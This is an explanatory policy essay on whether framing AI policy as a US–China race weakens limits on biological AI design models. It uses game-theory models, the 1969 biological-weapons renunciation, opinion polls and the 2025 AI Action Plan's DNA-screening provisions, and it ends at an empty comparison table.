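# Whether US–China race framing undercuts restraint on biological AI models

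## What is meant by race framing, and by restraint on biological AI models?

A biological AI model, also called a biological design tool, learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts how biological molecules behave or designs new ones. Scientists use these models to search for drugs, vaccines and useful enzymes. Some biosecurity specialists fear that the models could also help someone make a worse pathogen or toxin, and want to limit how people build, share or use them. In the United States, the debate over limits quickly turns to China, the other country that produces many such models. One side holds that talk of a race with China makes limits politically impossible, while the other answers that national-security arguments got biosecurity rules adopted in the first place.

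### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Protein models learn from known proteins how sequence relates to shape. In October 2026, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design and the chip company NVIDIA released one called RFD4-Proteina. A scientist describes the function wanted, and the model proposes proteins that might perform it, revising sequence and shape together. According to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026), its success rate on computational benchmarks is five to ten times that of earlier models. One doctoral student used it to design, in a few days, a pesticide-degrading enzyme many times better than a previous best that had taken months.

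Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, works on DNA instead. It was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease and write new sequences. In the best-known result, researchers tested 285 of its designs for a bacteriophage, a virus that infects only bacteria, and 16 worked (Arc Institute, *Evo 2*, 2026). The bacteriophage's genome has just 11 genes, so this is far from designing a complicated organism.

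General-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek learn mostly from text and code, and answer questions about biology and many other subjects. For anyone who wants to regulate, the most important difference between these and biological models is probably cost. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) puts the computing cost of training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, at about $10,000, compared with a reported $63 million for GPT-4. The largest biological training runs have since become more expensive. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, puts them in the high millions of dollars. Even those runs use about a hundredth of the computation of a frontier general-purpose model, and Epoch AI thinks biological models are limited more by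 a lack of good data than by computing power.

Universities built most of the models in that survey. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classes as notable, partly because that group includes the large general-purpose models.

Developers of biological AI models also often release them openly. A developer who releases open weights publishes the model's learned parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that the vast majority of leading biological tools are open in roughly this sense, and traces the habit to the norms of biomedical science. Epoch AI's wider count is a reason for some caution, since it found that 58% of models come with the code needed to run them but only 23% with open weights. This gap may matter less than it seems, because nearly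 half of the developers share their training data, and where a model costs a few thousand dollars to train, code and data together may be almost as useful as the weights.

The two types of model are also becoming harder to tell apart. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and reported laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. A rule that covers only models trained mainly on biological data would miss these models.

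### Why they raise concern about misuse

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes two worries. AI may lower the barriers to entry, so that people with less training can do what only experts could do before. It may also raise the ceiling of harm, by helping experts make something worse than what exists. The first worry is mostly about general-purpose models, and the second is mostly about biological AI models. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers the combination of the two, in which a general-purpose model acting as an agent can choose and operate specialised tools that its user would not know how to run.

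Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. There is some evidence of intent. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, of users who hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. But Claude is a general-purpose model, and asking for help does not mean the users succeeded. Moulange and colleagues (2023) knew of no public record of anyone using a biological design tool to cause harm, and they expected the danger to come first from well-resourced and technically competent actors, such as those in state weapons programmes. Halstead thinks most biological tools pose limited risk. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, a summary from a community of protein-software developers, notes that pathogens are hard to physically make and test, and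 that data linking genetic sequences to traits such as transmissibility is scarce. It also reports that many scientists expect the tools to help defenders more than attackers.

So the case for limits depends more on forecasts than on past harm. Political framing can therefore influence the outcome more than it could after an attack.

### Where restraint can act, and who pays

Restraint here means any deliberate limit on building, training, releasing or using a capability, whether a developer adopts it voluntarily or the law requires it. It can be applied at five points between the raw data and the finished experiment, and the burden falls on different people at each.

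Restraint can begin with the training data. Arc Institute left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants, animals and people, and confirmed that the omission made Evo 2 worse at prediction tasks on human viruses. Arc intended this, but it also makes the model less useful to researchers with good reasons to study those viruses.

A developer can also withhold a model's weights, which mostly hurts other scientists. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey are modified versions of an existing model, and 58 of them build on the ESM-2 family. Rosetta Commons notes particular concern about researchers in poorer settings, who depend on open software. Withholding weights also achieves little if users can switch to an equivalent foreign tool (the substitution problem).

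The next possibility is managed access, in which a developer gives the model only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked, and grades access by risk. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) called the cost prohibitive for the academic groups that commonly develop these tools, and concluded that managed access was probably the wrong choice for current tools. A large company that already runs its model on its own servers and knows its customers would find managed access much easier to implement.

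Further along comes the DNA order. A design on a screen is harmless until somebody makes it, and researchers usually buy their synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Synthesis screening means that these companies check orders for dangerous sequences, and check the customers who place them. The cost falls on the companies and their customers, and hardly at all on the people who build models. That may be part of the reason why, as Halstead reports, many tool developers support it. Screening also has an advantage that limits on models lack: an American supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the design came from an American model, a Chinese one or no model at all. (The buyer can still look for a laxer supplier, and new designs may not resemble anything on the supplier's list.)

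Finally, governments and universities can restrict risky laboratory experiments by requiring review beforehand, insisting on stricter safety precautions, or refusing to fund them. Scientists and their institutions lose time as a result, and sometimes the whole project.

### Race framing and threat framing

Race framing presents a policy choice as a contest with China that the United States must win. For example, *Allies in Innovation* (Rostoum, 2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for European Policy Analysis, recommends that the United States and Europe cooperate on biotechnology because this will "prevent China from establishing dominance in the field". Threat framing, or security framing, presents the choice as protection against attackers such as terrorists, lone actors or state weapons programmes. For example, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that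 AI in biology "could create new pathways for malicious actors", in a sentence that CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reprints at its start.

These are different arguments. In a race, relative position matters most, so a limit that slows American developers but not Chinese ones is a loss, even if it makes everybody somewhat safer. When the concern is an attacker, a limit can be worth having whoever is ahead, because its value lies in the harm it prevents. A rough way to tell the arguments apart is to imagine that China had fallen ten years behind. Rostoum's argument would lose most of its force, while the warning about malicious actors would still apply.

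People often mix the two. The plan that warns of malicious actors is titled *Winning the Race*. The subtitle of the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) is a milder mixture, which combines securing the United States with promoting innovation but names no rival.

A sentence about China may belong to either framing. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which CSIS also quotes, wanted the country to detect biological threats early to guard against "adversaries' misuse of biotechnology". Even if the adversary is China, that is an argument about stopping an attack. Both framings can also be used to argue for or against limits. Someone who cares only about the race may want to limit Chinese access to American weights and data, while a person concerned only with attacks may oppose a limit because defenders need the tools.

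The picture of two national teams is a simplification. Of the models whose developers Epoch AI could identify, 29% came from cross-border collaborations. That figure covers collaborations between any countries, not only the US and China.

### The two theses, and what would test them

The first thesis is that race framing makes limits on biological AI models harder to adopt. This is more plausible than the claim, which people sometimes make, that race framing makes limits impossible. It is also harder to check, since a single binding limit adopted during the race talk would refute the stronger claim. Good evidence for the first thesis would be a workable, seriously backed proposal that officials dropped or diluted, citing China as the reason. The evidence would be stronger if the same officials had accepted a similar limit where competition was not at issue.

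Showing that race framing undercut a proposal would require comparing it with the same proposal, in the same year, without the China argument. Nobody can observe that, and a proposal might have failed for many other reasons. EBRC argues that managed access is expensive and creates barriers for developers, an argument that would be just as strong if China had no biotechnology industry. According to CSIS's summary, Vice President J.D. Vance is sceptical of AI regulation because he thinks heavy rules squash start-ups and protect incumbents. There was also never much restraint to undercut. Halstead found that the reporting requirement for biological models under President Biden's executive order on AI covered at most three publicly known models. The absence of limits today is therefore weak evidence that race framing is the cause.

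The rival thesis is that security framing made some limits possible that would otherwise have failed. Supporting evidence would be a limit that officials justified by the threat of attacks and adopted over real resistance, preferably under an administration that dislikes regulation. The question is whether the same limit would have passed if officials had defended it on more routine grounds, such as good laboratory practice. Synthesis screening is the obvious candidate, but many tool developers already support it, so it might have passed without much talk of terrorism.

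Fear of accidents is another possible cause, and it is easy to confuse with fear of attack. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, observe that American policy has moved towards promoting dominance in AI, which suggests light regulation, but that policymakers may be especially keen to reduce biosecurity risks. They base this mainly on the White House's position that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak in Wuhan. They also mention that the National Institutes of Health decided in June 2025 to end funding for research that engineers new capabilities into pathogens. A leak is an accident, so rules made in response to one are poor evidence that arguments about attackers persuade policymakers, even when officials call the whole subject national security.

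Officials' stated reasons are unreliable evidence for either thesis. An official who opposes a rule because of its cost can cite China, and one who favours it for reasons unrelated to terrorism can cite terrorists.

Both theses could be true, because they may apply to different limits. Restrictions on training data, weights and access constrain the models, which are what the race is supposed to be about, while checks on DNA orders and experiments mostly do not. If that difference matters, race framing should do the most damage to limits on models, and security framing should succeed mainly with checks at DNA suppliers and in laboratories. The adoption of screening rules would then be weak evidence that a limit on weights could also be adopted.

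A simpler explanation predicts much the same pattern. Checks on DNA orders cost AI developers almost nothing, so they might succeed just because the AI industry has no reason to fight them. The most informative cases are those where cost and competition would lead to different outcomes. Officials might reject a limit on models because of China even though it is cheap to comply with, or pass a rule because they fear an attack even though it puts a real burden on American biotechnology companies.

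## Why might rivalry weaken restraint, and has it done so before?

A government can want a safer world and still refuse a limit because it expects a rival to use the pause to get ahead. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up taking risks that neither would have chosen alone. This can happen even if neither is reckless, as long as being ahead is worth something and each side doubts that the other would keep a promise to slow down.

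### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this worry into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They were modelling a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they think the model also fits other technologies where being first brings a large advantage.

Several teams compete. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

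A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random from a range between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

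Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk, ε, of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n. That gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if the fraction is 1 or more. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

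In this case, doubling the number of teams raises the risk of disaster as much as doubling the enmity. The table gives that risk, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
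| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

It is surprising that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team knows every capability, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by e, so a narrow lead means few precautions. (There is an exception to the rule that more teams are worse. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak, gambling team is then less likely to win.)

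In these terms, race framing mainly raises e by persuading people that a Chinese success would be a kind of disaster. The belief that the two countries are neck and neck makes matters worse.

However, the race model fits biological AI models badly in some ways, because it has one winner and one prize. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, argues that military competition in AI between the United States and China has no finish line and offers only minimal rewards for a temporary lead. Protein design seems similar. Laboratories keep releasing new models, many of them built on older ones, and a laboratory loses little by coming second in any given month. An attacker could also misuse the third-best model, so the danger does not come only from the winner.

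### Two countries, with invented numbers

A smaller example shows more clearly when restraint holds. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to adopt some limit on biological AI ("restrain") or not ("race"). The table shows invented payoffs for the United States under three sets of assumptions, and China's payoffs mirror them.

| What the two countries do | A lead is worth a little | A lead is worth a lot | The limit protects the country that adopts it |
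|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| US races, China restrains | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| US restrains, China races | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When a lead is worth only a little, the best American choice depends on what China does. If China shows restraint, the United States gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 from restraint and 2 from racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable once the two countries expect them.

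Washington's best choice then depends on what it believes China will do. If officials think there is an 80% chance that China will show restraint, restraint is worth 3.2 on average and racing 2.8. If they come to think the chance is only 50%, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5. Racing becomes the better choice once the chance falls below two thirds, even though China's intentions may not have changed. But once China sees the United States racing, its best response is to race too, so the American fear comes true and both countries get 2 instead of 4.

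When a lead is very valuable, the United States is better off racing whatever China does, so reassurance doesn't help. The two countries would need an agreement that made the penalty for cheating larger than the gain, and a way to detect cheating.

In the last column, the limit works at home even if China ignores it, so the United States should adopt it regardless. Synthesis screening might be an example. Whether a limit on model weights belongs in this column depends largely on how easily attackers could switch to Chinese models.

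Race framing can therefore undercut restraint in two ways, by exaggerating the value of a lead or by convincing officials that China is already racing. Threat framing draws attention to limits that work even if only one country adopts them. This reasoning treats each country as a single decision-maker, but companies that would lose money under a limit have good reason to tell the government that a lead is very valuable.

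### The critics of race talk

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were early to treat race rhetoric as a risk separate from any actual race. They warned that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper on the AI race, calling the story that the two countries are racing for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats the phrase. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a longer passage with a similar argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West.

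The evidence for this is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, that most of their influential advisers doubt it is imminent, and that there is no sign of a crash programme. Chinese policy has concentrated on putting existing AI to use across the economy. They think the real race is between American companies, which invoke fear of China to justify it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urges the United States not to provoke it. If these assessments are right, Washington is in the first column of the table and has the wrong belief about its rival.

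Opponents of regulation have repeatedly invoked competition with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models, would "let China take the lead on AI". An article in Transformer collects these examples and also counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan. (The article's author wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources.) *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the underlying belief that states should minimise rules because outrunning the adversary matters most. It argues that this belief has narrowed domestic regulation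 and reduced international initiatives to statements of principle.

It is much harder to show that the China argument works. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the campaign against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. According to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), Republican leaders in Congress twice tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI by attaching a ban to must-pass bills. The opponents of SB 1047 would presumably have fought it even without the China argument. Critics might answer that race talk weakens restraint earlier, by discouraging people from proposing limits. That is plausible, but there is no way to count the bills that were never written.

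China can be a serious competitor without chasing AGI, which weakens the claim that the race is a fiction. In 2017 its government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Because a government's intentions can change faster than its laboratories can, a cautious American official might reasonably plan for what China could do as well as what it currently seems to want. The critics' evidence about AGI also has little bearing on biotechnology, where the two countries could compete hard over drugs and enzymes without either believing in superintelligence.

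### Security talk as a way of getting rules passed

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Sacks meant this as a criticism, but if it is true, invoking China should also help get restrictions adopted, and in at least one area it has. The Biden administration used the rivalry to justify its 2022 export controls on advanced chips, which cost American companies sales. The controls are only a partial counterexample to the idea that rivalry weakens restraint, because they limit whom Americans sell to rather than what Americans build.

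Scholars of international relations have a theory about this called securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Somebody with authority, such as a president or a general, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. If the relevant audience accepts this, the issue leaves ordinary politics, and the government can take measures it could not normally justify. The declaration alone isn't enough, since many people announce existential threats and are ignored.

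The theory gives some reason for hope about biosecurity. If legislators came to see a rule as protection against an engineered pandemic, they might pass it quickly instead of arguing for years about its cost.

The exceptional measures that securitisation theory describes can speed up AI development as well as limit it. If people accept that the threat is a terrorist with a pathogen, the natural response is to control access to dangerous tools, but if they accept that it is Chinese supremacy, the natural response is to build faster. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which is just as exceptional as a ban. Because the theory can explain either outcome, it is a weak guide to which one to expect.

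Companies can also choose which threats to talk about. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that AI laboratories adopted the language of great-power competition to attract the regulation they wanted and avoid the rest. Wæver was wary of securitisation more broadly because it tends to replace open argument with secrecy and executive power, and he generally preferred to move issues back into normal politics. A biosecurity rule that rests on an emergency may also lose support when the emergency feels less urgent.

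A defender of security framing could accept most of this and still fairly say that ordinary politics has produced very few limits on biological AI. To judge whether security arguments would do better, we can look at how governments have behaved when they had to weigh the threat from a rival against a biological danger.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The closest precedent comes from the Cold War. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would dispose of its stockpile and would confine its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins. The United States had run an offensive programme since 1943 and received nothing from the Soviet Union in exchange for ending it.

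The decision followed a review by the National Security Council. Biological weapons looked unreliable on a battlefield because they act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also saw that a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mostly help weaker states, so the United States had an interest in discouraging others from developing one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive option, but Nixon overruled them.

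There was also public pressure. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, after a nerve agent test. Nerve agents are chemical weapons, but the public debate treated chemical and biological weapons together, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had already drawn criticism.

The Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government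 blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were just hiding their work better. This is the problem of belief from the two-country example, and it arose even though the United States really had stopped. Alibek's account does not prove that the Soviet leadership cheated for this reason. Soviet scientists also had career motives, and some had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce better weapons.

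Rivalry does not make restraint impossible. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, alone and without verification, while facing a much more hostile rival than today's China. It was still competing with the Soviet Union, and in 1970 the same administration began to deploy missiles that each carried several nuclear warheads aimed at different targets. Officials treated the two differently because they thought a lead in nuclear warheads was worth having and saw no such value in more biological weapons. Biological weapons therefore belong in the last column of the table.

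If that explanation is right, supporters of restraint can conclude from the case only that a country will give up something it does not much want. But biological AI models are useful for finding drugs and vaccines, and many people think a lead in them is valuable. Nixon could also close a government programme by order, and it had no investors to oppose him or patients waiting for its products. A decision about which risky experiments to fund is probably a closer modern equivalent than a rule on university and company software.

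The Soviet programme shows that a rival may sign a promise and break it, particularly when the forbidden work looks like ordinary medical research and nobody can inspect it. This is a strong argument against relying on an unverified agreement with China over biological AI, but weak evidence that Nixon was wrong to renounce biological weapons in 1969. An American stockpile of anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax, and the United States still had vaccines, detection and its nuclear deterrent. The Soviet Union had also worked on biological weapons for decades before the American renunciation, so the renunciation did not start the Soviet programme. Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have built fewer weapons if the United States had continued its own programme.

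The case only partly shows that security arguments produce restraint. The decision came through national-security channels, and the concern that weaker states would acquire the weapons was a security argument. But there was no emergency of the kind securitisation theory describes. Officials calmly assessed the weapons, judged them to be of little use, and gained some diplomatic credit for abandoning them.

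### Does mentioning China change people's minds?

Politicians who invoke China presumably think it persuades voters, and Americans do care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm. Of the 3,488 adults it surveyed in June 2026, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead (54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats). In the same survey, 36% thought China was ahead, while 12% thought the United States was.

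Respondents can say that leadership matters without giving anything up, however. When pollsters describe a trade-off, most people choose caution. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The firm had found a similar majority among 2,299 voters in March 2025, though that question mentioned American companies becoming less competitive globally. In the same 2025 survey, a majority wanted to slow China's AI development, so these voters were not indifferent to the rivalry.

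In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report on a 2025 Gallup survey that posed a similar choice without mentioning China. In that survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted speed even at the expense of such rules. Support for caution was the same in both polls, and support for speed was about twice as high in the Fox poll. That gap doesn't measure the effect of mentioning China, because Fox surveyed voters, Gallup surveyed all adults, and about a tenth of Gallup's respondents took neither side.

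To measure the effect of mentioning China, researchers would have to ask a random half of one sample about a limit on AI, and the other half about the same limit with China mentioned. None of these polls did so. Toscano and Stone came somewhat close to testing the rhetoric in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. They showed people an unattributed quotation from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, about cutting red tape to "help our companies win". Some 35% agreed and 21% disagreed, but the quotation did not name China. They also ran a randomised experiment on candidates' positions, but it concerned liability for harms to children, limits on state laws and permits for power plants.

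In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 pilot with 199 Americans, Zhang and Zu randomised whether a technology was described as coming from a foreign rival. They asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. Average support for an advanced technology was 3.5 when it was domestic and 2.6 when it came from a competitor. The difference, about 0.8 standard deviations, is large, but the sample is small. The result suggests that rivalry makes people want to restrict the rival's products, which is not the same as wanting looser rules at home.

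An older experiment, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes, came closer to testing arguments about the race itself. Researchers randomly assigned people to read one of several short articles or none. An article arguing that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China had little effect on readers' preferences. Another, warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, reduced support for more military AI spending by 27%. But everyone in the study had first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not show how people react when they first hear about the race. The researchers also asked about military spending and cooperation with China, not regulation.

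None of these surveys and experiments asked about biological AI models. People who would accept slower progress on chatbots might object to slower progress on cancer drugs, or they might be so frightened of engineered viruses that competition with China would hardly matter to them.

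## How did the 2025 AI Action Plan combine racing with biosecurity?

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July 2025, includes a rule on biosecurity alongside a great deal of talk about winning. The plan lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies but isn't a law. Most of the actions would help Americans build, use or export AI, and biosecurity comes on the last page.

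David Sacks, Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser) and Marco Rubio (as national security adviser) signed the plan. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the main staff drafter was Dean Ball, then at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

### Racing and open weights

The introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* begins by claiming that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It compares this race to the space race and calls victory imperative. The government's web page for the plan describes it as a "roadmap to win the race".

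The first group of actions tells agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. Agencies that fund AI should also consider a state's AI rules, and give less money where those rules might make it less effective. (The White House adds that it should not interfere with states that pass "prudent laws".)

This part of the plan also uses security language, but to support racing. In a quotation at the front, Trump calls technological dominance "a national security imperative", which is still race framing because it is about staying ahead of rivals. Counting a document's mentions of national security is therefore a poor way to measure concern about attacks.

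The plan names China only in passages about electricity, censorship in Chinese models and influence in international organisations. Elsewhere it refers to "competitors" and "adversaries". Readers still understood China to be the main rival. Axios (2025) reported that the plan "focuses on beating China", and the free-market R Street Institute published *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

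Racing bears most directly on biological AI models in the plan's passage on open weights. The White House favors open models partly because start-ups can adapt them, businesses can run them without sending sensitive data to another company, and academics need them for experiments. It also says they have "geostrategic value", because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. The White House considers the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and says the government should create a supportive environment for those who do. The passage has no exception for models trained on dangerous biological data.

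However, the actions that follow are mild. They would make computing power easier for academics and start-ups to get, and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. None of them would pay or press a developer to publish weights. The plan left laboratories as free as before to withhold a model, although they could no longer expect much encouragement from Washington to do so.

### The actions on biosecurity

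"Invest in Biosecurity" is the last item in the plan's third pillar, on diplomacy and security. It describes the promise of AI in biology, then warns that AI could help malicious actors make pathogens. The White House proposes screening for these actors and lists three actions.

The plan's most important biosecurity measure would require every institution that receives federal research money to get synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The machines these institutions use to make their own would need similar checks. The plan calls for enforcement mechanisms, whereas the Biden administration's version let suppliers simply attest that they followed the rules.

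The plan begins by attacking red tape, yet it includes this screening requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that race framing makes binding limits impossible. But a company or individual without federal research money could still buy from a supplier that does no screening.

Under another action, OSTP would bring government and industry together so that DNA suppliers can share data with each other. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security writes in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that, without such sharing, someone could split a dangerous sequence into fragments, order each from a different company and join them together, and no single supplier would see enough to become suspicious. She suggests that suppliers report worrying orders to a database run by a third party, which would protect customers' privacy because suppliers could not see each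 other's orders.

The remaining action is for CAISI, national-security agencies and research institutions to build and update AI evaluations. Its wording is identical in the preceding section and doesn't mention biology. The biosecurity section therefore has only two actions of its own, and both concern the supply of DNA.

The plan's biosecurity section refers to "malicious actors" and does not mention China. This is weak evidence that officials had terrorists in mind, since the plan's introduction doesn't name China either. The section's proposed remedy, screening DNA orders, is better evidence because it can catch people who have to buy DNA from a commercial supplier, while a state weapons programme could probably make its own.

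The preceding section, on testing AI for national-security risks, mixes racing and biosecurity more. The AI Action Plan warns there that the most powerful systems may soon help people develop biological and other weapons. It argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". This implies that being ahead gives the country time to prepare.

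This is a fairly good race argument for a safety measure, but the measure is testing, which restrains developers only if a bad result has consequences. The plan asks CAISI to work "in partnership" with developers and specifies no such consequences. The preview argument also fits badly with the passage on open weights. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, adversaries have it the same day, leaving no time to prepare. The White House does not discuss this problem, and the plan has no step at which a test could delay a release.

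### What the plan offers biological AI models

The plan does not limit how anyone trains, releases or uses a biological AI model. Its only explicit reference to such models is favourable and appears in a proposal to sequence the genomes of life on federal land. The White House says this would be valuable for training "future biological foundation models", which are large models that scientists can adapt to many tasks.

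Race language is prominent in this part of the plan. It says that other countries, including adversaries, have "raced ahead of us" in collecting scientific data, and that the United States must build the largest and best datasets in the world. The White House also wants automated laboratories that scientists can operate over the internet and minimum quality standards for biological training data. Federally funded researchers would have to disclose the non-sensitive datasets that their AI models use.

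That disclosure rule and the screening rule both rely on the government's power over researchers it funds. Officials were willing to use this power to make scientists both more careful about buying DNA and more open with data. The plan does not define "non-sensitive".

The sequencing proposal covers "all biological domains" and has no exception for pathogens. Strictly speaking, viruses fall outside the three domains of life, but dangerous bacteria fall within them. Hopkins recommends leaving out potential pandemic pathogens or restricting their data to people with verified identities or credentials. Arc Institute had already made a similar choice with Evo 2.

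Hopkins would also have CAISI set standards for dangerous datasets before anyone promotes the use of open biological models, and would require the automated laboratories to verify samples and keep records of users. It suggests narrow export controls on the weights of models that could help create a pandemic pathogen. The guide also questions whether the United States should pay for a huge sequencing effort and then give the results to everyone, because the congressional biotechnology commission had pointed out that China uses other countries' public data while closing off its own. Competition with China can evidently be a reason to restrict biological data as well as to collect it.

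The plan's evaluations might still cover a few biological models. The plan refers to "frontier" systems, which usually means the largest general-purpose models. Hopkins thinks some biological models pose comparable risks and deserve the same tests, though "that number currently would be very small". Size would be a poor way to choose them, because a relatively small model trained on more dangerous data can be more worrying than a large one. CAISI could offer these tests without any change to the plan, but it is not required to.

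### How the biosecurity items got in

In February 2025 the government asked the public what the plan should contain. According to R Street, the government wanted to know how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" without burdening companies unnecessarily, and received more than 10,000 comments.

Two of these came from prominent biosecurity organisations. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025) is from the Johns Hopkins centre, and *Public Comment* (Carter and Teran) is from NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. The table compares the two organisations' main requests with the final text.

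| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
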